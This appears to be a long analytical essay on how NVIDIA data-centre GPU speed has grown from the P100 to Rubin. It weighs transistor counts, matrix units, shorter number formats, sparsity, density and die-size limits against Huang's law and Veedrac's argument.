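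NVIDIA lists 224 blocks for Rubin, and its preliminary datasheet from June 2026 gives peak speeds of 4 PFLOP/s (4,000 TFLOP/s) in 16 bits, 17.5 in FP8 and 35 in FP4. The clock speed of 2.38 GHz comes from a weaker source, a user's post in Korean on valley.town titled *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*. The post also gives 32,768 4-bit multiply-adds per block per cycle. With NVIDIA's block count, these figures imply 34.9 PFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's FP4 rating.

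The figures below are for dense matrices, where the GPU carries out every multiplication. The P100 had no matrix units, so its figure is for 16-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores. The A100's 8-bit figure is for whole numbers because NVIDIA didn't introduce FP8 until the H100.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit FLOP per cycle | Transistors per FLOP per cycle, 16-bit (thousands) | 8-bit (thousands) | FP4 (thousands) |
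|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 14,000 | 1,067 | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 82,000 | 258 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 221,000 | 245 | 123 | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 541,000 | 148 | 74 | – |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,212,000 | 172 | 86 | 43 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1,680,000–1,835,000 | 183–200 | 46 | 23 |

(Rubin's 16-bit figure is a range because NVIDIA seems to have rounded the speed. A rating of exactly 4 PFLOP/s gives 200,000 transistors, but if each block does 8,192 FLOP per cycle, as on the B200, the speed is nearly 4.4 PFLOP/s and the ratio is 183,000.)

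The number of transistors per 16-bit FLOP per cycle fell by about three-quarters when matrix units arrived, and by another 40% with the H100. It has risen since, and is 24–35% higher for Rubin than for the H100. Some of the extra transistors do other work that AI models need. For example, SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin doubles the rate at which each block computes 16-bit exponentials, which language models use between matrix multiplications.

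A faster clock has offset most of this rise. The H100 reaches about 12,400 FLOP/s per transistor at 16-bit precision, the B200 10,800 and Rubin 11,900. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and 4.0 times its 16-bit speed, so peak performance has grown over these two generations almost exactly as expected from Veedrac's argument.

In shorter formats, speed has grown much faster than transistor counts. The H100's fastest floating-point format is FP8, at about 2 PFLOP/s. Rubin's is FP4, at 35 PFLOP/s, nearly 18 times as fast. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors and a clock 1.3 times as fast, and the remaining factor of 3.2 comes from using fewer transistors per operation. Of that, a factor of two comes from moving from 8 bits to 4, and the rest comes from Rubin also using fewer transistors than the H100 for 8-bit arithmetic.

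NVIDIA achieved that last improvement without a shorter format. From the B200 to Rubin, it doubled the FP8 and FP4 rates of each block but left the 16-bit rate roughly unchanged. The number of transistors per unit of compute therefore fell by almost half in one generation for AI developers who can use FP8, but rose for those who need 16 bits.

### Two estimates of growth

Estimates of how fast GPUs have improved depend heavily on whether they include matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. They found that peak speed grew by 62.3% a year in FP16, doubling every 1.43 years, and by 51.4% a year in FP32, doubling every 1.67 years. They put Epoch AI's rates at 36% for FP16 and 28% for FP32. Over ten years, FP16 speed would grow about 127-fold at their rate and about 22-fold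 at Epoch AI's.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's dataset covers about 170 devices from many manufacturers, including some that few people use. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs because most of the world's AI work runs on them.

The larger disagreement is about how to treat matrix units. Epoch AI tracks them separately from ordinary cores, while Del Sozzo and colleagues use the matrix-unit speed for any GPU that has them. They argue that matrix units and ordinary cores compete for space on the same chip, so measuring either alone misses the tradeoff between them. This is a good reason to pool the two when measuring how much faster a buyer's GPU has become, but a weaker reason to expect the pooled rate to continue, because the switch to matrix units happened only once.

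Comparing their first and last GPUs shows roughly how much the switch contributed. The C870 of 2007 reached 0.35 TFLOP/s in FP32. It had no 16-bit hardware, so the FP16 trend starts from the same number. The B300 of 2025 reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16 bits, about 6,400 times as much, or 63% growth a year. On ordinary FP32 cores it reaches only about 80 TFLOP/s, a 230-fold increase, or 35% a year, which is close to Epoch AI's growth rate. The remaining factor of 28 comes from moving the work to 16-bit matrix units.

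A further problem with the FP32 comparison is that, from the A100 onwards, Del Sozzo and colleagues count a format called TF32 as FP32. Epoch AI lists it separately. TF32 covers the same range of sizes as FP32 but has only 11 significant bits, the same as FP16. The A100 is eight times as fast in TF32 as in true FP32, so some of the 51.4% growth comes from lower precision.

Epoch AI's data doesn't fully separate ordinary arithmetic from matrix-unit arithmetic either. Its FP16 series for ordinary arithmetic lists the H100 at about 130 TFLOP/s, but it lists matrix-unit speeds for the B200 (2,200 TFLOP/s) and AMD's MI300X (1,300 TFLOP/s). These high values at the end of the series make the trend steeper, so the 36% probably includes some of the gain that Epoch AI meant to leave out.

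Epoch AI's estimate of FP32 growth also varies with the data. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, or about 35% a year, while a later Epoch AI article put growth in raw operations at around 20% a year. A range of 20–35% a year therefore seems more defensible for FP32 than any single figure.

### Which gains can repeat

NVIDIA's main number format for AI has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4, and each halving has roughly doubled peak speed. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. If both worked as well as the earlier ones, they would together make GPUs about four times as fast, the same as two doublings of the transistor count. (Huang's law, a popular measure of NVIDIA's progress in AI, mixes formats in this way, so it can't be extrapolated for long.)

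Even 4-bit formats are difficult to use because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. These formats therefore give each small group of numbers a shared scale factor that stretches the values over the right range. Patel and Chen suggest that NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, is more accurate than the industry-standard format partly because its groups are smaller. Converting a model to such a format takes extra computation, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that methods that suit one kind of data often don't suit another. They doubt that the growth rates they measured will continue, partly because formats can shrink only so far.

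NVIDIA has also raised peak speeds through sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. Starting with the A100, its matrix units can run twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in one of the matrices are zero. Models don't naturally have this pattern, so developers have to set half the values to zero, which can make the model less accurate.

In practice this has rarely worked well. Patel and Chen write that sparse programs on the H100 fall far short of doubling the speed, because of accuracy problems, poorly optimized software and power limits, and that most AI labs ignore the feature. Sparse figures can still appear in comparisons. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times as fast in 8-bit whole numbers as in FP32, but the chip's dense ratings give a factor of 30. For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises 50 PFLOP/s for running models in NVFP4, but a datasheet footnote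 identifies this as a sparse figure, and the dense figure is 35 PFLOP/s.

A designer can also free up space by removing other circuits. In the B300, a 2025 revision of the B200, NVIDIA gave up most of the GPU's capacity for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientific simulations use but AI doesn't need. The B300 has fewer than eight FP64 cores per block, while the A100 has 32. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU of that year was 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64. But the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two times. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer that NVIDIA reused the FP64 transistors, though NVIDIA doesn't publish how much area each kind of circuit takes up.

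Suppose matrix units take up a fifth of a chip and FP64 circuits a tenth. Giving all the FP64 space to matrix units would raise their speed by half, but this could be done only once. NVIDIA has also cut back on other formats. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, while Rubin does only 250 trillion.

NVIDIA has reversed some of these cuts. It rates Rubin at 33 TFLOP/s in FP64 on ordinary cores, which restores the performance cut in the B300 and almost matches the H100's 34. NVIDIA says many simulations don't consist mainly of matrix multiplication and need enough FP64 hardware to keep up with the memory. For FP64 matrix multiplication, though, it now uses software instead of dedicated circuits. The software combines several passes through the low-precision matrix units to get a more precise answer. NVIDIA says this reaches 200 TFLOP/s on Rubin, compared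 with 67 on the H100's dedicated hardware. Scientists therefore lose less from the removal of FP64 matrix circuits than it first appears.

Still, new formats and designs have kept arriving, with matrix units in 2017, sparsity in 2020, FP8 in 2022 and FP4 in 2024. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, reports that at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA presented Rubin's "adaptive sparsity" as the next step in this series. If the hardware can find values to skip without developers pruning the model first, it may avoid the problem that kept most labs from using sparsity before. NVIDIA says adaptive sparsity preserves accuracy.

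The history of the V100 also supports this reply. According to Patel and Chen, NVIDIA added the matrix units only a few months before it finished the design. Someone extrapolating from the P100 in 2016 would have had little reason to expect them, and would have failed to predict a fourfold fall in the 16-bit ratio within a year.

Designers may also be able to get more performance from the existing formats. An FP8 multiplier forms about an eighth as many one-bit products as an FP16 one, but FP8 is only twice as fast as FP16 on the H100 and B200, and about four times as fast on Rubin. Designers might be able to increase this speedup further, but only until delivering the numbers and adding up the products takes more hardware than the smaller multipliers save. These gains have come at irregular intervals and from different sources, so there is some reason to expect more of them but no steady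 rate to extrapolate.

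## How much of past performance growth came from transistors

Estimates of how much manufacturers and chip designers each contributed to past gains in GPU speed vary widely. Manufacturers supplied most of the extra transistors, while designers supplied the matrix units and shorter number formats. Manufacturing seems to explain nearly all of the growth in gaming performance, but NVIDIA's chief scientist credits it with a factor of only three in a 5,000-fold gain for AI.

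These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. If a GPU becomes eight times as fast and has four times as many transistors, its speed has doubled three times and its transistor count twice. Transistors then account for two of the three doublings in speed.

### Veedrac's check on games

Veedrac compared the RTX 3090 with the GTX 590, a high-end card from 2011. By his figures, the newer card has 9.4 times as many transistors and runs games 5.4 times as fast. Performance therefore grew as the 0.75 power of the transistor count, which means speed doubled three times for every four doublings of transistors. He warned readers not to rely on the exact number.

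The transistor count looks wrong, however. The GTX 590 has two chips with 3 billion transistors each, and dividing the 3090's 28.3 billion by the count for just one chip gives 9.4. With both chips included, the 3090 has only 4.7 times as many transistors, and the exponent rises to about 1.1. Some datasets deliberately count only one chip on multi-chip cards, as *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) does.

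The corrected exponent is probably too high. Games rarely ran twice as fast on two chips as on one, and NVIDIA clocked the GTX 590's chips lower than the same chip in the GTX 580 to limit heat. The 590 was therefore slow for its transistor count, which makes any later card look better by comparison.

Single-chip cards give a fairer test. Veedrac puts the RTX 3080 at 1.65 times the game speed of the RTX 2080. In reviewers' tests at 4K, the RTX 4090 was roughly 1.6 times as fast as the 3090, and the RTX 5090 was roughly 1.3 times as fast as the 4090.

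| Cards compared | Transistors | Game speed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 590 to RTX 3090, one chip counted | 9.4× | 5.4× | 0.75 |
| GTX 590 to RTX 3090, both chips counted | 4.7× | 5.4× | 1.09 |
| RTX 2080 to RTX 3080 | 2.1× | 1.65× | 0.68 |
| RTX 3090 to RTX 4090 | 2.7× | 1.6× | 0.47 |
| RTX 4090 to RTX 5090 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4 |
| RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 | 3.3× | 2.1× | 0.62 |

The exponent varies widely from one generation to the next, but from the 3090 to the 5090 it is below Veedrac's 0.75. He seems to have reached a reasonable number for recent cards because of a counting error on an old one.

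Peak speed has kept up with transistors much better. It rose 2.9-fold from the 3090 to the 5090, an exponent of 0.91, and 66-fold from the GTX 580 to the 5090, an exponent of 1.2. So most of the recent shortfall in games comes from games using a smaller fraction of peak speed. This may be partly because a very fast GPU more often has to wait for the CPU. The newer cards also devote some transistors to ray tracing and matrix units, which conventional game tests don't use.

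### Separating silicon from design

Transistor count is a crude measure of the gains from better manufacturing, because newer transistors can also switch faster and use less energy. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to account for all of these gains. They defined a chip's "specialization return" as its total performance gain divided by the gain expected from its physical resources. If a card runs a game six times as fast as an older one, and its silicon alone should have made it five times as fast, the return is 1.2.

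To estimate the expected gain, they built a model from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are the manufacturing process, the chip's area or transistor count, its clock speed and its rated heat output, which limits how many transistors can be active at once. They then compared the model's predictions with published frame rates for 24 popular games, each tested on more than 20 GPUs. For the period from 2011 to 2017, they reported five results in detail. Dividing each total gain by the return gives the part that the model attributes to silicon:

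| Game test | Gain in frame rate | Specialization return | Gain from silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crysis 3, 1080p | 4.15× | 0.95 | 4.4× |
| Battlefield 4, 1080p | 4.59× | 1.16 | 4.0× |
| Battlefield 4, 1440p | 5.05× | 1.14 | 4.4× |
| GTA V, 1080p | 5.07× | 1.27 | 4.0× |
| GTA V, 1080p, slowest frames | 5.91× | 1.44 | 4.1× |

In Crysis 3, the newer cards performed slightly worse than expected from their transistors alone. In the test most favourable to design, design accounts for only about a fifth of the doublings in performance. The results for energy are similar. Frames per joule rose 4.7- to 7.5-fold, but design contributed a factor of only 0.99 to 1.47.

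Fuchs and Wentzlaff also compared whole GPU generations over a longer span, from the 65 nm process to 16 nm. For each pair of generations, they averaged the speed ratio over all the games tested on both. If a pair shared fewer than five games, they linked it through other generations. Frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold, while the return was between 1.0 and 1.6. NVIDIA's 16 nm generation had about the same return as its 65 nm generation.

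The return rose and fell within that span. The first design on a new process tended to get less performance from its silicon than the last design on the old process, and later designs on the same process made up the loss. Recent gaming cards fit this pattern. The RTX 4090 was the first of NVIDIA's top gaming cards on its process and gained little performance for its added transistors, while the 5090 stayed on essentially the same process and gained a lot for its added transistors. Comparing two cards at different points in this cycle can therefore make transistors look much more or less useful than they are over the long run.

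Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that even keeping the return constant is hard, because larger and more complex chips need new designs and programming methods to deliver the same relative gain. Their result suggests that designers turned extra transistors into proportionally more speed but rarely did better than that, which is close to what Veedrac's argument relies on.

Their model treats the chip's clock speed as a physical input, so it overstates silicon's contribution when designers rearrange a circuit to run faster. Their data also end in 2017, before matrix units could have affected games.

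Outside graphics, design sometimes mattered much more. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied image-recognition networks running on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. Performance on one network, AlexNet, rose about 24-fold over a few years, and the return improved up to sixfold. Researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation, and the chips came from only two process generations. But the fastest designs no longer had the best returns, because their extra speed came mainly from using more of the chip.

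In Bitcoin mining, where the calculation never changes, the best dedicated chips did about 600,000 times as much work per unit of area as an early CPU. Roughly a factor of 1,000 came before or with the first dedicated chips, and the remaining factor of 600 came as those chips improved. Silicon accounted for a factor of about 300 of that later gain, so design only doubled performance after the switch to dedicated chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff concluded that moving to a new kind of hardware gives a large one-time boost. NVIDIA's switch to matrix units in 2017 seems to have given a boost of this kind.

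### Clock speed

Sun and colleagues called higher clock speeds the most important factor in the growth of GPU performance, followed by larger chips and higher power limits. In their data on 4,031 processors released since 2000, including 1,929 GPUs, GPU clock speeds tripled from around 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. The largest jump came in 2016, when NVIDIA raised clock speed from 1,216 MHz on the GTX 980 to 1,733 MHz on the GTX 1080.

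Sun and colleagues' ranking is hard to reconcile with the total gain. NVIDIA's C870 of 2007 reached 0.35 TFLOP/s, and the fastest GPUs in their data reached about 16 TFLOP/s, a 46-fold increase. Even if clocks tripled, the other factor of 15 must have come from doing more arithmetic in each cycle, which mostly means having more cores. The paper didn't divide the gain this way. It discussed transistor shrinking separately and called it essential to the growth in transistor counts, so the ranking seems to cover only the gains beyond those from shrinking.

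The tripling of clock speed is probably an overstatement for NVIDIA's cards. The starting point of 600 MHz fits the circuitry around the cores in early cards, but the cores ran faster. The C870's 128 cores must have run at about 1.35 GHz to reach 0.35 TFLOP/s, and going from there to 1.8 GHz is an increase of only a third. Epoch AI's data for all manufacturers also implies a smaller rise, of 1.7-fold.

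### Huang's law

These results all concern graphics or FP32 arithmetic. For AI, NVIDIA has advertised much faster growth under the name "Huang's law", after Jensen Huang. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Huang set out the idea in a keynote, and the *Wall Street Journal* popularized the name in 2020. The newspaper said that AI chips' performance more than doubled every two years. That understated NVIDIA's own data, which showed a 317-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling about once a year.

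The data came from Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, who later published a breakdown. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 TFLOP/s, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. These are his factors:

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
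|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work each | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger total area of silicon | – | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

NVIDIA concludes from these figures that engineers can no longer rely on smaller transistors for most of their gains. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, the company's own account of the 2023 talk, calls this a "post-Moore's law era". Dally expected Huang's law to continue. According to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026), he told an audience in Singapore in May 2026 that architecture was supplying more and more of the gains.

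But Dally based his factor for the manufacturing process on performance per watt, not transistor count, as he explained in the same lecture, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The spacing between metal wires, which he considers the dimension that matters, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three from 28 nm to 4 nm. The names of the processes might suggest a factor of seven, but he said they are "a little bit made up".

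Placing wires about three times as close together in both directions leaves room for up to nine times as many transistors in the same area. Energy use has improved much more slowly, so performance per watt does not reflect most of the growth in density. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X's 7.1 billion, but Dally's factors for process and silicon area together come to only six.

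From the K20X to the B200, the speed on Dally's chart doubled 12.3 times and the transistor count doubled 4.9 times. Measured in doublings, transistors therefore match 40% of the growth, compared with 13% for Dally's process factor. Design and shorter formats still contributed more than transistors, but by a much smaller margin than Dally's threefold gain from process, out of a 5,000-fold total, suggests.

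Measuring energy instead makes sense because a chip at its power limit can do more work only if each operation uses less energy. Extra transistors don't help if the chip lacks the power to switch them on. On that view, Dally's factor of three is the part of the manufacturing gain that mattered. However, NVIDIA also allowed its GPUs to use more power. According to Dally's 2024 slides, energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so the other factor of four came from higher power.

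Dally's factors also don't quite work as a breakdown of energy savings. Without the factor for silicon area, they multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain on the same slides. The factor for number formats is rough too. In the lecture, Dally said that each halving of the format cuts energy use about fourfold, which would give nearly 64 for three halvings, but he gave the total as 32. His breakdown is best read as a rough guide to which changes mattered most.

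### Keeping the number format fixed

Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law compares different kinds of arithmetic. NVIDIA's 2024 version runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, to the B200, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. This gives a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The highest rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found was 73% a year, for 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity. They also note that the law rests on only five GPUs or generations.

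The change of format also lowers the transistors' share of the growth. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 reaches about 2,250 TFLOP/s, which is 118 times the P100's speed, rather than the 1,000 times found when the formats differ. The B200 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100, which accounts for 55% of the doublings in 16-bit speed, compared with 38% when the formats differ. Most of the rest comes from matrix units.

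A commenter in a forum discussion of long-term AI growth goes further in this direction, estimating that FLOP/s per unit of chip area grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, with precision and sparsity held constant. The commenter attributed a factor of about 1.25 to higher transistor density and only about 1.1 to NVIDIA's chip design. (The two factors multiply to 1.375, so the figures are rounded.) On this estimate, density accounts for about 70% of the growth.

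The commenter gave no data, and the total may have come from a different measure. Epoch AI had found the same 35% a year for the FP32 speed of a whole GPU, which differs from speed per unit of area because GPUs have also become larger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also uses a factor of 1.35 a year, for improvements in chip efficiency.

NVIDIA's specifications provide an independent check on the commenter's figures. The V100 of 2017 and Rubin of 2026 both have matrix units, so comparing their dense 16-bit speeds excludes the gain from switching to that hardware. The V100 is one piece of silicon close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print, and Rubin has two such pieces. If all three pieces have about the same area, density rose from 21.1 billion to 168 billion transistors per piece, or 26% a year. FLOP/s per transistor doubled over the nine years, or 8% a year. Together, these gains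 raised FLOP/s per piece by 36% a year, which supports the commenter's figures for NVIDIA's largest chips.

### Why the answers differ

The same calculation gives very different shares for transistors depending on which GPUs and tasks it covers:

| Comparison | Gain in speed | Gain in transistors | Transistors' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X to B200, FP32 to sparse 4-bit | 5,100× | 29× | 40% |
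| P100 to B200, 16-bit to sparse 4-bit | 1,050× | 13.6× | 38% |
| P100 to B200, 16-bit throughout | 118× | 13.6× | 55% |
| V100 to Rubin, 16-bit matrix units throughout | 32× | 16× | 80% |
| RTX 3090 to RTX 5090, games | 2.1× | 3.3× | Over 100% |

(A share above 100% means that transistor counts grew faster than performance.)

Precision and the choice of period explain most of the spread in the estimates for AI. Only comparisons that begin before 2017 include the arrival of matrix units. Veedrac acknowledged in *the pace of progress 4 years later* that AI chips had sped up so much, partly through specialization, that his claim about transistors was "lost in the noise". Comparing the V100 with Rubin, which both have matrix units, removes much of that noise, and his claim holds up well in that comparison.

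Performance growth depends on the workload, because a game can't replace its arithmetic with 4-bit matrix multiplication. NVIDIA uses matrix units to generate or sharpen parts of the picture in games, but conventional frame-rate tests leave this out. These tests measure what extra transistors do for a fixed task, which is closer to Veedrac's question than Huang's law is.

The rest of the disagreement is about what to count as Moore's Law. From the V100 to Rubin, speed doubled five times. Higher density accounts for three doublings, the second piece of silicon for one, a faster clock for about 0.6, and using fewer transistors per FLOP for the remaining 0.4. Moore's Law therefore accounts for 60% of the growth if only density counts, or 80% if all the transistors in the GPU count. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also attribute clock speed to the silicon, which would raise the figure to more than 90%.

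Dally counts the second piece of silicon separately, and joked in a lecture in Singapore that NVIDIA had "kind of cheated" by calling the two pieces one GPU. If density is also counted only for its effect on performance per watt, little of the growth is left to credit to Moore's Law, which he called "largely dead" in the same lecture.

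## Where more transistors per GPU come from

If the number of transistors per FLOP stays flat, GPUs can keep getting faster only if each one has more transistors. That number is the product of three factors:

transistors per GPU = transistors per mm² × area of each die × number of dies

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the 300 mm disc on which manufacturers print chips. Between the A100 and Rubin, NVIDIA roughly tripled transistor density and went from one die per GPU to two, while the area of each die hardly changed.

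### Density, area and number of dies

The die areas up to the H100 come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. NVIDIA has not published areas for the two latest GPUs. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* puts each B200 die at about 800 mm², and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives about the same area for Rubin.

| GPU | Year | Process | Transistors (billions) | Dies | Area per die (mm²) | Density (millions per mm²) |
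|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | 2013 | 28 nm | 7.1 | 1 | 551 | 12.9 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 1 | 610 | 25.1 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 1 | 815 | 25.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 1 | 826 | 65.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 | 1 | 814 | 98.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4 nm | 208 | 2 | about 800 | 130 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 336 | 2 | about 800 | 210 |

These counts leave out the memory chips that share a package with the processor. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of this memory, which uses one transistor per bit. The memory therefore has about 2.3 trillion transistors, seven times as many as the processor.

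Dividing each row by an earlier one gives the contribution of each factor:

| Step | Transistors | Density | Area per die | Number of dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 1.48× | 1.50× | 0.99× | 1× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.60× | 1.32× | 0.98× | 2× |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.62× | 1.62× | 1.00× | 1× |
| A100 to Rubin | 6.20× | 3.20× | 0.97× | 2× |

The extra die matters most in the step from the H100 to the B200, where it accounts for almost three-quarters of the growth in transistor count, measured in doublings. From the A100 to Rubin, it accounts for 38%. With only one die, Rubin would have 3.1 times as many transistors as the A100 instead of 6.2 times, and the count would have doubled every 3.7 years instead of every 2.3.

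Some of the growth in density didn't come from smaller transistors either. NVIDIA made the H100 and B200 on versions of the same 4 nm process. According to a magazine article on Readly (2024), the B200 has two dies because the newer version wouldn't fit substantially more transistors into a given area. Yet each B200 die has 104 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100. Even if each die were 858 mm², the largest a chipmaking machine can print, its density would be 23% higher than the H100's.

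The process had probably allowed the B200's density all along. NVIDIA made the RTX 4090's chip on the same process and in the same year as the H100, and put 76.3 billion transistors on 608.5 mm². That is 125 million per mm², close to the B200's density. The H100 may have been less dense because it has more circuits for communicating with memory and other chips, which have few transistors for their area.

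New manufacturing processes therefore account for at most a 2.4-fold increase in density, the product of the 1.50-fold and 1.62-fold gains. That is slightly less than half of the doublings in transistors per GPU between the A100 and Rubin.

Rubin's gain in density may also be overstated. According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA moved circuits for outside communication from the main dies to small separate dies, or chiplets. If NVIDIA's total of 336 billion transistors includes those on the chiplets, the main dies have fewer than 168 billion each.

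### How manufacturers raise density

Veedrac's doubling time of 2.5 years for density fits the endpoints of the period he covered. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors on 12 mm², or about 190 per mm². Apple's M1 of 2020 had 16 billion on about 120 mm², or roughly 134 million per mm². This is a 700,000-fold increase, or one doubling every 2.5 years. (Veedrac also wrote that density had risen more than 30-million-fold over the 50 years, but that would require a doubling every two years.)

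NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have fallen behind this pace. From the K40 to Rubin, density doubled about every 3.2 years, and from the A100 to Rubin, every 3.6 years. Part of the recent slowdown comes from NVIDIA taking longer to adopt a new process. It launched the A100 about two years after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes these chips, began volume production at 7 nm, but launched Rubin more than three years after TSMC started production at 3 nm.

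Designers build most logic from standard cells, small rectangular circuits that each do a simple job. The spacing between transistor gates largely sets a cell's width. Its height depends on the spacing between wires and how many parallel wires must fit across it. In the past, manufacturers shrank both spacings by about 30% per generation, which doubled density. If they shrink both by only 10%, density rises by 23%. Redesigning the cell to be five wires tall instead of six brings the total gain to 48%.

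Such redesigns are hard because the transistors in a shorter cell have less room to carry current. For years, manufacturers have made the channel of each transistor from one or more upright fins and shortened cells by using fewer, taller fins. In their 2 nm-class processes, TSMC and Intel have replaced the fins with a stack of thin horizontal sheets surrounded by the gate. This gives the gate better control of the channel and lets more current flow through a given width of silicon.

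Moving the power wires to the back of the chip also saves space. A conventional chip has both its signal wires and its power wires above the transistors. Power wires have to be fairly wide to keep their resistance low, so they take up room that signal wires could use. A manufacturer can instead thin the wafer from behind and run the power wires along its back. The cells can then be shorter, and designers can place them closer together because the signal wires are less crowded. Intel does this in its 18A process and estimates that the change improves the use of area by 5–10%.

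Designers could also stack transistors. Standard logic uses two complementary types of transistor, usually side by side. Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff* that putting one type on top of the other could double density. That doubling would equal 2.5 years of growth at Veedrac's rate, but manufacturers don't yet stack transistors this way in commercial processors.

TSMC and Intel state the following gains for their recent and announced processes:

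| Process | Compared with | Stated gain in density |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3E (3 nm) | TSMC N5 (5 nm) | about 1.6× for logic, 1.3× for a mixed chip |
| TSMC N2 (2 nm) | TSMC N3E | at least 1.15× for a mixed chip |
| TSMC A16 | TSMC N2P | 1.07–1.10× for a mixed chip |
| TSMC A14 | TSMC N2 | more than 1.2× for logic |
| Intel 18A (2 nm class) | Intel 3 (3 nm class) | up to 1.3× |
| Intel 14A | Intel 18A | 1.3× |

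TSMC's mixed chip is half logic, with the rest divided between on-chip memory and analog circuits. It gains less density than pure logic because memory and analog circuits don't shrink as well. A16's transistors are much like those of N2P, an improved version of N2, and most of its added density comes from putting the power wiring on the back of the chip.

These are much smaller steps than Veedrac's trend requires. TSMC began volume production at 5 nm in 2020 and at 2 nm in late 2025. By TSMC's figures, a mixed chip became about 1.5 times as dense over those five and a half years, whereas the trend's doubling every 2.5 years would have made it 4.6 times as dense. In late 2025, Veedrac himself found a "stark lack of progress", with the densest chips only about 35% denser than in 2020. He noted, however, that the M1 had been ahead of the trend and that density had often fallen behind the trend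 just before a major new process.

Rubin's 1.62-fold gain over the B200 exceeds the mixed-chip figure and matches what TSMC states for logic alone. This makes sense if NVIDIA moved some of the circuits that shrink badly onto chiplets, but it can't get a further gain by moving the same circuits again.

If NVIDIA moved Rubin's two dies from 3 nm to A16 and got TSMC's density gains for mixed chips, the GPU would have about 420 billion transistors, a quarter more than it has now. Doubling Rubin's transistor count would therefore take about 1.6 times as much silicon, even on A16.

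### The limit on die size

To print a chip, a lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, and focuses a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. It exposes one rectangle, then moves the wafer and exposes the next. The largest rectangle that standard machines can expose, called the reticle limit, is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm².

Until 2017, NVIDIA could fit more transistors on a GPU by making the die larger. The V100, released that year, reached the maximum die size for practical purposes, and die area has contributed nothing to transistor growth since. The V100's die has 48% more area than the K40's, which accounts for more than a third of the doublings in transistor count between them. The increase from the P100 to the V100 came almost entirely from area, because density rose by only 3%.

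Veedrac argued that die size is a choice, citing Cerebras, which makes a single 46,225 mm² processor from a whole wafer. The lithography machine still prints the processor one rectangle at a time, but Cerebras adds wires across the gaps where manufacturers normally cut. A processor can therefore exceed the reticle limit, though this requires a very different design from NVIDIA's.

The limit will soon tighten for some processes. The newest lithography machines print finer lines but expose only half the usual area, 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². Intel plans to use them for its 14A process. Manufacturers can still make larger dies by joining two exposures precisely, or by using the new machines only for layers that don't need a continuous pattern. The simpler option is to build each GPU from more, smaller dies.

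Smaller dies also waste less silicon. Suppose a wafer has 0.1 random defects per square centimetre. The chance that a die has none is e^(−0.1 × area in cm²), which is 45% for an 800 mm² die and 20% for a 1,600 mm² die. Testing the smaller dies before pairing them would more than double the share of the wafer that ends up in perfect GPUs. The real difference is smaller because manufacturers can turn off defective cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention better yields as an economic benefit of using several dies. Each of NVIDIA's two dies is about as large as the H100's, so NVIDIA gets this benefit only in comparison with a single die that would be too large to make.

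### Several dies in one package

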